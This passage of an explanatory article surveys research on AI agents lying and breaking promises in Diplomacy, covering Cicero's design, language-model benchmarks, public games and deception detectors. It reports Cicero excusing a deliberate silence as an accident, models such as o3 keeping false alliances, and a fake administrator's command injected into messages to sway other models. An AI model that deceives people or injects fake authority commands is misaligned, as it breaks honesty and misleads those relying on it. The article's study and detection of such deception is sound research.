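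People also lied more often to Cicero than to each other. They marked 273 of their messages to it as lies, or about 5.3 percent, compared with 2.0 percent of their messages to other people. The researchers attribute this to a belief among players that Cicero didn't hold grudges. If so, the result fits the theory of repeated games, which predicts more lying where players expect less retaliation.

### Tactics and talk

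Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if it had played only as well as the human players. But it also finished with more centers on average than they did as each of the seven countries. As Austria, Cicero averaged 7.9 centers and the human players averaged 1.0. The gap was smallest for Italy, where Cicero averaged 4.1 and the human players averaged 3.9.

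Persuasion can't explain much of this lead. Cicero and the people each tried to persuade in roughly 8 percent of their messages, but people succeeded with each other about twice as often as Cicero did with them.

The team also tested the value of talk in 180 games in which Cicero played all seven countries, but only three could send messages. In a third of the games those three wrote normally, in another third only their messages about game actions got through, and in the rest the program replaced their messages with random ones from old human games.

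The type of message hardly affected results. Messages about game actions did best, gaining a player an estimated 0.2 centers over random messages, with a 95 percent interval from a loss of 0.5 to a gain of 0.9. Playing France instead of Russia gained a player 2.8 centers. Cicero's results in these games therefore came almost entirely from its moves and its starting position.

That conclusion may not hold in games with people. Copies of Cicero rarely change their moves because of what another copy writes, whereas a person who received random messages would probably stop cooperating with the sender. Still, the result and the low persuasion rate together make it unlikely that Cicero won many games through clever lying.

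### Why its developers wanted it to be honest

Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, says a Diplomacy player has to lie sparingly because each lie makes the other player less likely to trust the liar in future. Zijlstra gives this strategic reason for Cicero's honesty in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' stories about surprising AI behaviour. MetaAI_Official had made the same argument on Reddit, saying that the best players lie very infrequently.

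Cicero can't estimate how much a lie would hurt it later in the game. Its developers decided in advance that it should be honest, and built that into the way it writes every message. Cicero is therefore designed to write honestly even on the last turn before a fixed deadline, when it has no future trust to lose and an agent that weighed the consequences each time would start lying.

Zijlstra also reports that Cicero stopped writing to a player once it had decided to stab them. It would generate several honest messages about its intentions, and the filter for strategic value would reject them all. Cicero sometimes also went silent when an ally turned down its plan and suggested one that was worse for Cicero.

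If Cicero was still trying to work with the player on the next turn, it often opened with an excuse such as "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time". Zijlstra presumes that it learned this from people, who often write such excuses after a silence. The excuse worked surprisingly well as long as Cicero didn't use it repeatedly on the same player. Many players accepted that Cicero had made an understandable mistake and kept cooperating.

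This excuse is more damaging than the one about the girlfriend. Zijlstra's argument for honesty depends on players losing trust in someone who lets them down. By passing off a deliberate choice as an accident, Cicero could avoid that loss of trust and keep what it had gained on the board.

### Meaning a promise and keeping it

An agent can make a promise sincerely and still fail to keep it, and people do this too. In one of the 24 games, a person playing France agreed to keep Burgundy clear, marked the message as true, and then moved into Burgundy. Another, playing England, told Germany that it was holding London, marked that message as true, and then moved the army from London to Edinburgh. In a sample of 1,611 messages from people, experts identified 16 as lies, but the senders had marked only three of those 16 as lies.

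Park and colleagues consider a commitment honest only if the speaker means it at the time and later upholds it. The LessWrong post argues that the second requirement is too strict. For example, someone who agrees to share a flat and then gets a dream job in another town hasn't lied, but should tell the would-be flatmate promptly. Cicero falls short even of this milder standard, because when its plan turns hostile, its filter tends to block the message that would warn the other player.

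Austria can safely leave Vienna empty only if Cicero's promise is sincere and Cicero then sticks to its plan. Suppose 95 percent of Cicero's promises are sincere, and it sticks to its plan in 80 percent of those cases. Austria would then get what Cicero promised only about 76 percent of the time, not counting insincere promises that come true by accident. Better filters could increase the share of promises that are sincere, but they wouldn't make Cicero stick to its plan more often.

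The developers could raise the second by giving more weight to conversations when Cicero chooses its orders. In the earlier example, where taking Vienna was worth 0.06 more than supporting Austria, the weight would have to be about ten times as large for Cicero to keep its promise. But that weight favours whatever a person would probably do after the same conversation, so increasing it would also make Cicero copy more of people's mistakes.

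## Do general-purpose language models keep their agreements in Diplomacy?

Cicero needed a planner, filters and training on thousands of human games to make its messages fit its moves. A general-purpose language model has none of these. It can still play if a program describes the board in words and passes on its messages and orders, but nothing ensures that its orders match its messages. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) built such a program, which they call a harness, and used it to estimate that four models broke between a third and a half of their promises, although some of these breaches were probably mistakes.

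### How an untrained model plays

The harness gives the model a written list of all units and supply centers. For each of the model's own units, it adds the neighbouring provinces, the nearest foreign units and the nearest centers to capture. The model also sees recent orders and their results, its current goals, its rating of every other power on a five-point scale from enemy to ally, and a private diary.

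In the main tests, a turn went as follows:

1. In each of three negotiation rounds, the seven players wrote messages at the same time, either to particular powers or to everyone.
2. Each model wrote itself a summary of the talks, including what it had agreed to do and whether it intended to do it.
3. It then read the board description and a list of legal moves, reasoned about them, and wrote an order for each unit.
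4. If an order was invalid, or the model took more than 30 seconds, the program asked again. If that failed too, the unit held.

Some details of the prompts, which Duffy and colleagues print in full, make promises harder to keep. One prompt warns the model that it won't see the full negotiation log when it chooses its orders, so a promise missing from the summary may be lost. The list of legal moves also leaves out support for other powers' units. If Italy has promised to support Austria's attack on Munich, it has to work out that the order is legal and how to write it. But a sample of the board description shows which foreign units could support the player's own moves, so it is easier to ask for support than to give it.

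The prompts tell the model to expand aggressively and avoid holding. They set 18 centers as the goal and add that "Nothing else will do", so the model shouldn't settle for a draw. They don't tell the model whether to keep its word.

### The benchmark

To compare models, Duffy and colleagues always had the tested model play France. Devstral-Small, an open-weight model with 24 billion parameters, played the other six powers. Each model played 20 games, which ran until 1925 unless somebody won earlier. The score was

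year of survival + centers owned + years saved by winning early

The published scores fit this formula if years count from 1900. A model that survives to 1925 with 10 centers gets 25 + 10 = 35 points. One that wins in 1915 with 18 centers gets 25 + 18 + 10 = 53.

OpenAI's o3 averaged 41.2 points, Moonshot's Kimi-K2 40.6, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash 39.5 and Mistral-Small 31.1. Models that people rated highly in general conversation tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.65. Honesty doesn't count toward the score, so the team measured it separately.

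### How many promises did the models break?

The team analyzed eight games for each of four models, again with the tested model as France. One copy of the language model GPT-4o picked out promises in France's messages, and the analysis kept only the one it was most confident about. A second copy compared that promise with France's orders on the same turn and decided whether France had kept it.

The table shows the percentage of promises that each model broke. The last row averages the four types of promise, weighted by how often each model made each type.

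| Type of promise | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Qwen3 | Mistral-Small | Kimi-K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality: stay out of a conflict | 10.4% | 25.3% | 23.2% | 29.9% |
| Defence: don't attack, or protect | 18.9% | 34.1% | 28.7% | 49.3% |
| Offence: join an attack | 59.8% | 62.3% | 78.1% | 61.6% |
| Support: back another unit or position | 65.8% | 74.4% | 76.0% | 71.8% |
| All promises | 34% | 44% | 46% | 51% |

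Models that make different kinds of promises are hard to compare by a single overall rate. Nearly half of Kimi-K2's promises were offensive, compared with about one in twenty of Mistral-Small's. If each model had made the four types in equal numbers, their overall rates would have been almost the same, at 53 and 52 percent. The gap between Kimi-K2 and Gemini-2.5-Flash is more robust. With Gemini's mix of promises, Kimi-K2 would still have broken 48 percent, mainly because it was much more likely than Gemini to attack players it had promised to leave alone.

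Eight games per model is a small sample, and the promises within a game aren't independent, because one quarrel can lead to several broken promises. Duffy and colleagues call the overall rates preliminary.

### Promises to act and promises to hold back

All four models broke most of their promises of support and joint attack, but kept most of their promises of neutrality and defence. Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models have some understanding of when a promise would put them at a strategic disadvantage, and that they break the promises that would most limit their freedom.

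Passive play could produce the same pattern. Many of the models, especially the smaller ones, ordered their units to hold more than half the time. Holding automatically keeps a promise not to attack and breaks a promise to join an attack. A model could therefore look reliable on neutrality and treacherous on support even if its promises had no effect on its orders.

Finding out whether a promise affected a model's orders requires knowing what the model does when it has promised nothing. Suppose a model's messages have no effect on its orders, and that it attacks a given neighbour on 20 percent of turns and supports a given foreign unit on 2 percent (these numbers are invented). It would then break 20 percent of its promises not to attack that neighbour and 98 percent of its promises to support that unit.

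By that standard, the high breach rates for support look less bad. The four models kept 24 to 34 percent of their support promises, and they probably wouldn't have given so many of those particular orders by chance. Their messages probably influenced their moves, though not reliably. The good record on neutrality may mean very little, because it is easy for France to keep a promise to stay out of a war between Russia and Turkey.

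The same problem affects the finding that models broke more promises to their immediate neighbours. France has most reason to betray its neighbours, but they are also the only players it can easily attack.

### What counted as a promise?

The first judge's instructions define promises broadly, to include explicit commitments such as "I will", suggestions that begin with "Let's" or "We should", and general statements about future cooperation. If France writes "Let's attack Munich together" and Germany's other neighbours decline, France has promised nothing in the ordinary sense. The judge could still record a promise, and then a betrayal when France does something else.

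Several rounds of talks make this more likely. France might suggest one plan in the first round and agree to a different one in the third. The analysis keeps the statement that the judge is most confident about, which may not be the last one.

Conditional promises are also hard to judge. For example, Italy might promise to support Austria if Austria leaves Trieste. If Austria stays, Italy can withhold support without breaking its promise. The first judge labels such promises as conditional, but the second judge's instructions are to go by the promiser's own actions, and don't include checking whether the other side met the condition.

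Duffy and colleagues tested the judging on 50 messages with three copies of GPT-4o set to different levels of randomness. The copies agreed 84 percent of the time, and Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.5. Kappa is

(actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

so these figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 68 percent agreement. The copies achieved only half of the possible improvement on that. They are also the same model, so they could agree on the same wrong answer. A comparison with human experts, like the one that exposed many false alarms in the study of Cicero's broken commitments, would be a better test.

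### How much could mistakes explain?

Between 6 and 14 percent of orders were invalid, depending on the model. If a model tries to keep its promise but writes an invalid order, the program eventually replaces the order with a hold, which looks the same as a refusal to help.

At that rate, errors can't explain most of the broken promises. But the error rate for support orders is probably higher than the average, because Duffy and colleagues report that models seldom ordered support and often got it wrong when they did. Kimi-K2 broke about 72 percent of its support promises. The table shows how many it would have broken by choice at three assumed error rates.

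| Promised support orders lost to errors | Support promises broken by choice |
|---|---|
| 10% | 69% |
| 30% | 60% |
| 50% | 44% |

Even if the model got half of its intended orders wrong, it would still have chosen to break 44 percent of these promises. "Chosen" is used loosely here, because it includes promises that the summary omitted and suggestions that nobody accepted.

The second judge has no category for mistakes. It can label a broken promise opportunistic, strategic, chaotic or a response to pressure, or it can give no context. A mistyped support order would probably count as "chaotic", which the judge's instructions define as a breach without strategic or verbal backing.

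The rates also depend on the prompts. When the team rewrote the prompts to encourage attacks, Mistral-Small's share of hold orders fell from 58.9 to 24.1 percent, and Devstral-Small won nine games out of ten as France instead of three. In one version, the team told models to support their own attacks first and their allies' moves second. The same model would presumably break more promises of support if it followed this instruction.

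### A betrayal that the count would miss

The judges compare a promise only with the orders on the same turn, so they miss agreements that fail later, as happens in one of the clearest betrayals in the paper.

Kimi-K2 played France and Devstral-Small played Italy. In Fall 1906, France demanded that Italy pull back two armies. In return, it offered to move its army from Piedmont to Tuscany, to discuss a demilitarized zone in the Alps, and to leave Italy secure. Italy did everything France had asked, but France invaded in Spring 1908. France had noted in its private diary that the army in Tuscany was "positioned to threaten Italy" and could move on Rome.

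The diary is stronger evidence than a judge's label because it shows that France chose the attack deliberately, though it doesn't show whether France had already planned it in 1906. France kept the most specific part of its offer by moving to Tuscany, but it broke the broader promise of peace.

In another game, Kimi-K2 played Turkey and o3 played Russia. Russia demanded Constantinople in return for a ceasefire, and Turkey trusted the offer and gave up the city although it could have defended itself. Russia took Constantinople, moved on Ankara the next turn, and had eliminated Turkey by Fall 1905. Duffy and colleagues conclude that Kimi-K2 bullies weak opponents and gives in to strong ones. That may be right, but the two games also differ in country and position, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the opponent.

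### Did its promises hold o3 back?

When the models could talk, o3 scored only 0.65 points more than Kimi-K2. Without communication, its lead on the same benchmark grew to 3.1 points. Other players had rated their relations with o3 much more favourably than those with Kimi-K2, so Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relations made it less likely to take centers from its allies.

This would be an interesting result, because it would mean that agreements restrain a strong model without any enforcement. But the evidence is weak. The lead without talk is statistically significant (*p* = 0.021) and the lead with talk is not (*p* = 0.79), but this doesn't mean that the two leads differ significantly from each other. Working back from the *p*-values, the standard errors are roughly 1.3 and 2.4 points. The standard error of the difference is then about

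√(1.3² + 2.4²) ≈ 2.7 points

The lead shrank by 2.45 points, which is less than one standard error. Chance could easily account for it.

Even if talk did shrink the lead, promises might not be the reason. Kimi-K2 may gain more from talking in other ways, for instance by threatening weaker models into giving way, as it did with Italy. The promise analysis also doesn't cover o3, so it can't show whether o3 kept its promises more often than Kimi-K2 did.

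The harness's Critical State Analysis mode offers a better way to test the idea. It replays a single turn 30 to 120 times under different conditions. Researchers could take positions in which o3 has agreed not to attack an undefended ally, delete the agreement from half of the replays, and compare how often o3 attacks with and without it.

Duffy and colleagues used this mode to study persuasion instead. They set up a position in which every other power considered Turkey an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to improve relations by a particular method. Mistral-Small played all the other powers. An attempt succeeded if another power stopped rating Turkey as an enemy, which doesn't mean it trusted Turkey enough to leave a center undefended. Lies and sincere apologies worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy, though lies succeeded only 11 percent of the time. A fake administrator's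 command inserted into the message succeeded 31 percent of the time.

### The public games of 2025

The harness first became known through public games. In June 2025 the media company Every launched a Twitch stream of games, each played by seven language models chosen from a pool of 18. According to Every's *AI Diplomacy*, each model could send up to five messages per negotiation phase. Every's *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You?* mentions dozens of games, some lasting 36 hours.

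Alex Duffy, who built the project, wrote that o3 schemed and manipulated the other models, while Anthropic's Claude often chose peace over victory. The launch statement on Product Hunt's *AI Diplomacy* page said that Claude 4 Opus refused to betray anyone even when it was losing. Xataka On's *A Programmer Had ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Other AI Models Play* reported that o3 kept up false alliances for more than 40 turns and told different players different stories.

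These impressions come from selected games and are hard to turn into a ranking of honesty. A model that never attacks its allies may be loyal or just playing passively. The later benchmark offers some indirect support for the description of Claude. As most models gained centers, they increasingly rated the other powers as enemies, but Claude Opus 4 was the exception. However, the benchmark's promise analysis didn't include any Claude model.

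The later figures give little reason to think that the most successful models succeeded because they betrayed others, although Every's headline said they had learned to lie and betray. Kimi-K2 broke the most promises and Gemini-2.5-Flash the fewest, yet their benchmark scores were about a point apart, well within the margin of error. Mistral-Small broke nearly as many promises as Kimi-K2 and scored far lower than either model.

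All of these models date from 2025. A newer contest tests deception more directly, but it doesn't test promise-keeping. In *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win*, Patel (2026) had models play Blood on the Clocktower, a game in which some players secretly belong to an evil team and have to hide it. Patel found that models could now carry out secret schemes together but were still limited in long-term planning. Evil players in that game lie because the rules give them that role, whereas a model playing Diplomacy can choose whether to be an honest ally.

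### Do models negotiate like people?

People judge an offer partly by how it is presented. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) studies this by sorting the content of messages into eight tactics, such as discussing moves, building rapport, giving reasons, apologising and reassuring. Qwen3-8B, a small language model, labelled the messages. The team had first tested several models on 128 messages, and Qwen3-8B, given instructions and examples, came closest to the labels of three experts.

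In human games from webDiplomacy, players who used more of any of the eight tactics tended to gain more centers that year. Talk about specific moves had the strongest correlation, at 0.24, followed by rapport at 0.20. These correlations are modest, since 0.24 means that move talk accounts for about 6 percent of the variation in gains. Every tactic was also closely related to the number of sentences a player wrote, and a player who is doing well has more units to discuss and more people who want to talk.

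Li and colleagues suggest that detailed talk about moves works as a costly signal, because it takes analysis to produce and reveals something about the sender's plans. This is true of honest plans, but a language model can easily write a false plan in just as much detail, so detail should be weaker evidence of sincerity when it comes from a model.

The team then had language models write messages for situations from the human games. The models used a different mix of tactics from people, and training on human messages brought them closer to the human style. But such training changes only how a model writes. Unless something like Cicero's intents ties its messages to its moves, a model trained to sound more like a person might win more trust without becoming more reliable.

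### Telling a lie from a mistake

Researchers have measured broken promises more cleanly in simpler games. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), nine models each announced an exact action and then chose one in private, so nobody had to decide whether a vague sentence was a promise. For each of 20,428 deviations, a judge read the model's reasoning and scored its awareness from 1 to 5. A model that never mentioned its announcement scored 1, and one that reasoned about whether others could observe it scored 5.

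Shi and colleagues also recorded each model's private plan before its announcement. In the games with the most deception, over 90 percent of deviations from the announcement were already in the plan. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and almost never do what it announced in another, so a betrayal rate from Diplomacy may be a poor guide to how a model behaves elsewhere.

The Diplomacy harness already collects most of the data a similar analysis would need. After the talks, each model writes down which moves it has agreed to and whether it intends to carry them out. Researchers could compare this summary with the model's orders.

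| Summary after the talks | Orders | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Intends to keep the promise | Invalid order, replaced by a hold | Mistake |
| Intends to keep the promise | A different, valid order | Change of plan |
| Intends to break the promise | A different, valid order | Planned betrayal |
| Doesn't mention the promise | A different, valid order | Forgotten, or never a real agreement |

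Separating breaches by the harm they do would also help. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) compared agents' declared intentions with their next actions in a game about shared resources. Even without permission to lie, agents made false declarations 44 percent of the time. Most of these were bluffs, in which an agent announced an attack and didn't carry it out, or diversions, in which it attacked somebody else. With permission to lie, the rate rose to 65 percent, but backstabs (attacks after a promise of peace) hardly changed. A single rate of dishonesty would not have shown this difference. In Diplomacy, too, an ally who fails to join an attack usually does less damage than one who takes an undefended center.

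Agents may show high rates of apparent deception without pursuing their own advantage. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 agents ordinary goals in a simulation and didn't mention deception. Among agents whose goals were fully aligned, 28.65 percent of messages counted as deceptive, compared with 21.65 percent among competitors. Agents with the same goals have little to gain by misleading each other, so some of those messages may not have been attempts to deceive.

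## Can a player tell that a promise will be broken?

By the time an agent punishes a broken promise, it has already suffered the loss. If Austria knew beforehand that Italy meant to take Vienna, it could refuse the deal or keep its army at home. Before the players reveal their orders, Austria can look for clues in how Italy writes and in what Italy stands to gain on the board.

### Signs in the wording

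*Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* looked for warning signs of betrayal in 145,000 messages from 249 online games between people. The researchers identified friends from their orders rather than their messages, counting two players as friends if they had repeatedly supported each other's units over at least three seasons. A betrayal was a friendship that ended in at least two hostile acts, such as invading the friend's territory. The researchers matched each betrayal with a lasting friendship of similar length from a similar stage of the game, then compared the messages that the pairs sent while both players still seemed friendly.

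Players who later betrayed a friend wrote more positively than players in lasting friendships, perhaps to compensate for what they were about to do. They also wrote less about future plans than their victims did. Over the whole friendship they were slightly more polite than their victims, but they became less polite as the attack approached.

These signs are weak. A classifier that used them could tell a season in a doomed friendship from a season in a lasting one 57 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent by chance. The researchers also tested whether it could tell when a betrayal was about to happen, which was true of 14 percent of the seasons in doomed friendships. They scored it by F1, which combines precision (the share of warnings that are right) with recall (the share of real cases that the classifier catches):

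F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The classifier had an F1 of 0.31. A classifier that gave a warning every season would have an F1 of 0.25 (precision 0.14, recall 1), so the wording added only a little.

The paper reports that its classifier predicted betrayal better than the victims, who didn't see it coming. But the researchers studied only friendships in which the victim kept helping until the end. A player who noticed the signs and stopped helping in time might not appear in the data as a victim, so the comparison doesn't show that people are bad at noticing the signs.

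Older alliances are also less likely to end. An alliance that had lasted two seasons had a 35 percent chance of ending, compared with 23 percent for one that had lasted ten or more. A long record of cooperation would be less reassuring from DeepMind's Learned Deviator, which keeps its contracts until it reaches a position that favors breaking them.

### Lies that players labelled themselves

Attacks don't reliably show who lied, because a player can attack a friend without breaking a promise, or lie without attacking afterward. For *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020), Denis Peskov and colleagues therefore asked the players in twelve games between people to label the messages. Senders marked each message as true or false, and recipients marked whether they believed it. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, later counted 842 lies among the 17,289 messages, or 4.9 percent.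 In one of these lies, Italy assured another player that "every single message I've sent you all game has been truth".

Recipients caught about 20 percent of the lies, and only a quarter of their accusations were right. A neural network that Peskov's team trained on the conversations and the balance of power did about as well. In the games that *More Victories, Less Cooperation* describes, only 3 percent of people's accusations against each other were right, which is hardly better than guessing.

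Later classifiers have improved only slowly. In *PU-Lie*, Kuwar, Maurya and colleagues (2025) combined an encoding of each message's text with features such as hedging, sentiment and recent changes in the players' scores, using a method that allows for unlabelled lies. It reached a macro F1 of 0.60 on Peskov's data, which they report as the best result so far. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 for lies and the F1 for truthful messages, and a program that labelled every message truthful would score about 0.49. If the method's F1 were 0.95 on truthful messages, it would be only 0.25 on lies, close to the human recipients' 0.225.

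All this evidence comes from people. An AI agent may not show the same signs, and a language model could rewrite a false promise until its tone and level of planning looked normal. Wording also can't reveal a betrayal that the speaker hasn't planned yet. Cicero, for example, can write a promise that matches its current plan, then drop that plan a minute later.

### Offers that look like bait

Italy's incentives may be visible on the board even if its messages reveal nothing. Wongkamjan and colleagues built a detector that looks for offers that are too good to be true, using the value function from Cicero. It works as follows:

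1. A program translates a message into abstract meaning representation and extracts the proposal, which consists of the orders that the proposer wants from the recipient and the orders that it promises in return.
2. Cicero's policy supplies the orders that the recipient would probably give otherwise. The program also considers orders with which the proposer could break its promise.
3. Cicero's value function estimates how well both players would do under different combinations of these orders. The program uses the estimates to calculate three numbers, called bait, switch and edge.
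4. A small neural network takes these numbers, together with an encoding of the text by the language model BERT, and estimates the probability that the message is deceptive.

Let *r* be the recipient's own plan and *r*′ the orders that the proposer wants from it. Let *p*′ be the orders that the proposer promises and *p* the orders that break the promise. If *u*<sub>R</sub> and *u*<sub>P</sub> are the recipient's and proposer's expected scores, then

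bait = *u*<sub>R</sub>(*r*′, *p*′) − *u*<sub>R</sub>(*r*, *p*′)

switch = *u*<sub>R</sub>(*r*′, *p*′) − *u*<sub>R</sub>(*r*′, *p*)

edge = *u*<sub>P</sub>(*r*′, *p*) − *u*<sub>P</sub>(*r*, *p*)

In an example from the paper, Italy has a unit in Trieste and could attack Vienna. Austria says that Turkey is about to attack its army in Serbia and begs Italy to support that army. Austria actually wants to take Trieste.

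| Measure | What it estimates | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Bait | Italy's gain from supporting Serbia instead of attacking Vienna, if Austria is sincere | 0.054 |
| Switch | Italy's loss if it supports Serbia and Austria attacks Trieste | 0.102 |
| Edge | Austria's gain, when it attacks Trieste, from having persuaded Italy to support Serbia | 0.011 |

All three numbers are positive, so the offer is attractive to Italy, dangerous to accept and useful to a dishonest Austria. But an honest offer can look the same, because any good deal has some bait and any deal that relies on a partner's help has some switch.

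The method also leaves out the most obvious number, which is how much the proposer would gain by breaking its promise once the recipient has complied:

temptation = *u*<sub>P</sub>(*r*′, *p*) − *u*<sub>P</sub>(*r*′, *p*′)

This is close to φ, the immediate gain that the Learned Deviator calculates before it breaks a contract. DeepMind's honest agents don't estimate φ for their partners, though they could, since they already have networks that value every player's position. In the earlier example, Austria would find that Italy could expect 0.22 from taking Vienna and 0.16 from keeping its word, so Austria could turn the contract down.

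### How well did the detector do?

Wongkamjan and colleagues tested the detector on 1,000 messages from Peskov's games, 80 of them lies. For comparison, they gave the board, the conversation and Cicero's prediction of the sender's orders to Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They either asked it directly whether the message was deceptive or had it check the message against the predicted orders.

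| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Human recipients | 0.252 | 0.203 |
| Peskov's neural network | 0.263 | 0.171 |
| Llama, asked directly | 0.095 | 0.551 |
| Llama, checking predicted orders | 0.147 | 0.065 |
| Fixed thresholds for bait, switch and edge | 0.140 | 0.429 |
| Full detector | 0.950 | 0.238 |
| Full detector, only on messages that propose moves | 0.868 | 0.413 |

Llama flagged 455 messages when asked directly, and 412 of them were truthful. It did barely better than flagging messages at random. Giving it the three numbers or telling it to reason step by step didn't raise its precision. But this was a small model from 2024, so the result is weak evidence of what the best current models could do.

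The full detector flagged only 20 messages and was right about 19. With so few warnings, its true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 75 percent to nearly 100 percent. The training messages also came from the same twelve games, so the network may have learned the habits of particular players. The text must matter a lot, because fixed thresholds did so badly. But Wongkamjan and colleagues don't report a text-only version, so it is hard to tell how much the incentives add.

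In the one false alarm, Germany promised Russia not to interfere with a Russian move and asked Russia to keep its Baltic fleet defending Sweden. Germany could have made a short-term gain by betraying Russia, but it kept its word. A player may keep a promise even when it has a motive to break it.

The detector missed 61 lies. It found no specific moves to evaluate in 41 of them and mistranslated the messages in the other 20. When the researchers corrected the translations by hand, recall rose from 0.238 to 0.300. The method can't detect many of the other lies because they aren't about moves. A rough keyword sort found that only 286 of the 842 lies in the whole collection mentioned things like moves, attacks or support.

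The researchers ran the detector on webDiplomacy messages, where nobody had labelled the lies. It flagged 1.4 percent of the messages. Human reviewers, who could see the orders that followed, agreed that 72.7 percent of the flagged messages were lies. This rate is a fairer guide to the detector's precision in new games, although reviewers who judge by the orders may count an honest change of plan as a lie.

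Nobody has yet shown that the warnings help a person during a game, and Wongkamjan and colleagues leave that question to future work. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) proposes a test in which two equally good players play a game that rewards lying, and only one has the detector. If the detector works, that player should win more than half the time. The paper warns that a detector could learn quirks of one game, so researchers should also try it on related games.

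### Why rare lies make warnings unreliable

Even a good detector gives many false warnings when lies are rare. Suppose 5 percent of messages are lies, and a detector catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 10 percent of truthful messages. Out of 10,000 messages, 500 are lies and 9,500 are truthful. The detector gives 450 correct warnings and 950 false ones, so about two thirds of its warnings are wrong.

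The table compares this detector with three others at the same rate of lying. The last two rows use the error rates that Llama and the full detector had in Wongkamjan and colleagues' test.

| Lies caught | Truthful messages flagged | Correct warnings | False warnings | Share of warnings that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 450 | 950 | 68% |
| 90% | 1% | 450 | 95 | 17% |
| 55% | 45% | 276 | 4,254 | 94% |
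| 24% | 0.1% | 119 | 10 | 8% |

Overall accuracy is a poor way to judge a detector, because a program that never gave a warning would classify 95 percent of these messages correctly.

A smaller share of warnings would be wrong if the detector looked only at messages that are more likely to be false. Of 344 messages for which experts had written out the negotiated moves, 59 (17 percent) were lies. At that rate, about 35 percent of the warnings from the detector in the first row would be wrong. The language models that Duffy and colleagues studied broke between a third and a half of their promises. If 40 percent of promises were false, 14 percent of the warnings would be wrong, assuming that the detector worked as well on language models as on people.

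A warning can be useful even when it's probably wrong. Suppose that relying on a sincere promise would raise Austria's chance of winning by 0.02, and relying on a false one would lower it by 0.06. Austria should decline if the chance of a lie is above one quarter, because

0.75 × 0.02 = 0.25 × 0.06

If the detector in the first row gives a warning, the chance that Italy is lying rises from 5 to 32 percent. Austria should then decline, even though Italy is probably honest. Without a warning, the chance falls to about 0.6 percent, and Austria should accept.

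### What would false accusations do to permanent punishers?

DeepMind's Sanctioning Agents punish only a breach they can see in the orders, so they never punish a partner that kept its promise. If they instead punished a partner at a warning sign, one false alarm would end the alliance for the rest of the game.

Suppose Italy sends Austria 50 truthful messages and the detector's errors are independent. Suppose also that permanent punishment would lower Italy's chance of winning by 0.20, and that a real breach always leads to it. Punishment then deters Italy only to the extent that staying honest makes punishment less likely. The last column therefore multiplies 0.20 by Italy's chance of avoiding a false accusation.

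| Truthful messages flagged | Chance that an honest Italy avoids punishment | What Italy loses by breaking its word |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 0.19 |
| 1% | 61% | 0.12 |
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.001 |

With the worst detector, Italy will almost certainly face punishment whatever it does, so it may as well take Vienna. False accusations therefore harm honest players and remove the reason to be honest.

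Human suspicion would be nearly as bad a basis for permanent punishment. In the games from *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, people wrongly marked about 7 percent of each other's truthful messages as lies. If recipients had cut off every sender they suspected, an honest player would have had slightly less than an even chance of sending ten messages without being cut off.

In practice, a detector's errors would probably fall on the same players again and again. It might repeatedly flag a player who writes very cheerfully and never flag one who writes plainly. Fewer honest players would suffer than if the errors were spread evenly, but those who did would lose one partner after another for reasons unrelated to their conduct.

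Even a defensive response can start a feud if the warning comes after a player has signed a contract. Suppose Austria signs a Propose-Choose contract to attack Munich with Italy's support, and then receives a false warning that Italy will take Vienna. If Austria keeps its army at home, it breaks the contract. Italy gives the promised support and sees that Austria didn't attack. If Italy is a Sanctioning Agent, it then punishes Austria for the rest of the game. Had the warning come before Austria signed, Austria could have declined without breaking a contract, and the two could have made a deal on the next turn.

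## Do agents keep more promises when they will meet again or need not win alone?

Diplomacy encourages betrayal partly because one player's win is everyone else's loss. The agents described so far also start each game with no record of how anyone behaved in the last one, so a betrayal in one game can't hurt them in the next. Researchers have changed the payoffs in Diplomacy itself, but the evidence about meeting again and reputation comes from simpler games.

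### Points for disbanding armies

In *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues introduced a version of the game in which players score by keeping fewer units than their centers could sustain. After each Winter, every player receives

welfare points = supply centers owned − units on the board

The game ends after a fixed number of years. Each player tries to collect as many points as possible, and there is no single winner.

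A power with five centers and five units earns nothing. If it disbands all five units, it earns five points a year, but any neighbour that still has an army can take its centers unopposed. The seven players together earn 34 points a year if they own the whole board and have no units, and nothing if they are fully armed. They can therefore all improve their scores at the same time, which is impossible in ordinary Diplomacy.

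An agent also loses points by preparing a betrayal. Suppose Italy and Austria agree to disband their last armies this Winter, but Italy keeps one, takes Vienna with it next Fall and then disbands it. The table shows what Italy gains if nobody retaliates.

| Years left after this Winter | Points lost by keeping the army | Points gained from Vienna | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
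| 5 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

Italy has no reason to cheat with one year left. It could gain more by cheating with five years left, but the other powers would have time to rebuild their armies and take its centers.

Mukobi and colleagues proved a similar result for a simplified board with at least six players. Each player takes one neutral center, everyone disbands in an agreed year, and the others seize the centers of anyone who cheats. No player gains by cheating alone unless the agreed year leaves exactly two years to play, which gives a cheat time to profit but doesn't give the others time to retaliate. Everyone scores more the earlier they disband. The proof doesn't require that players would still want to retaliate once somebody had cheated, so it doesn't rule out empty threats.

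### How language models played it

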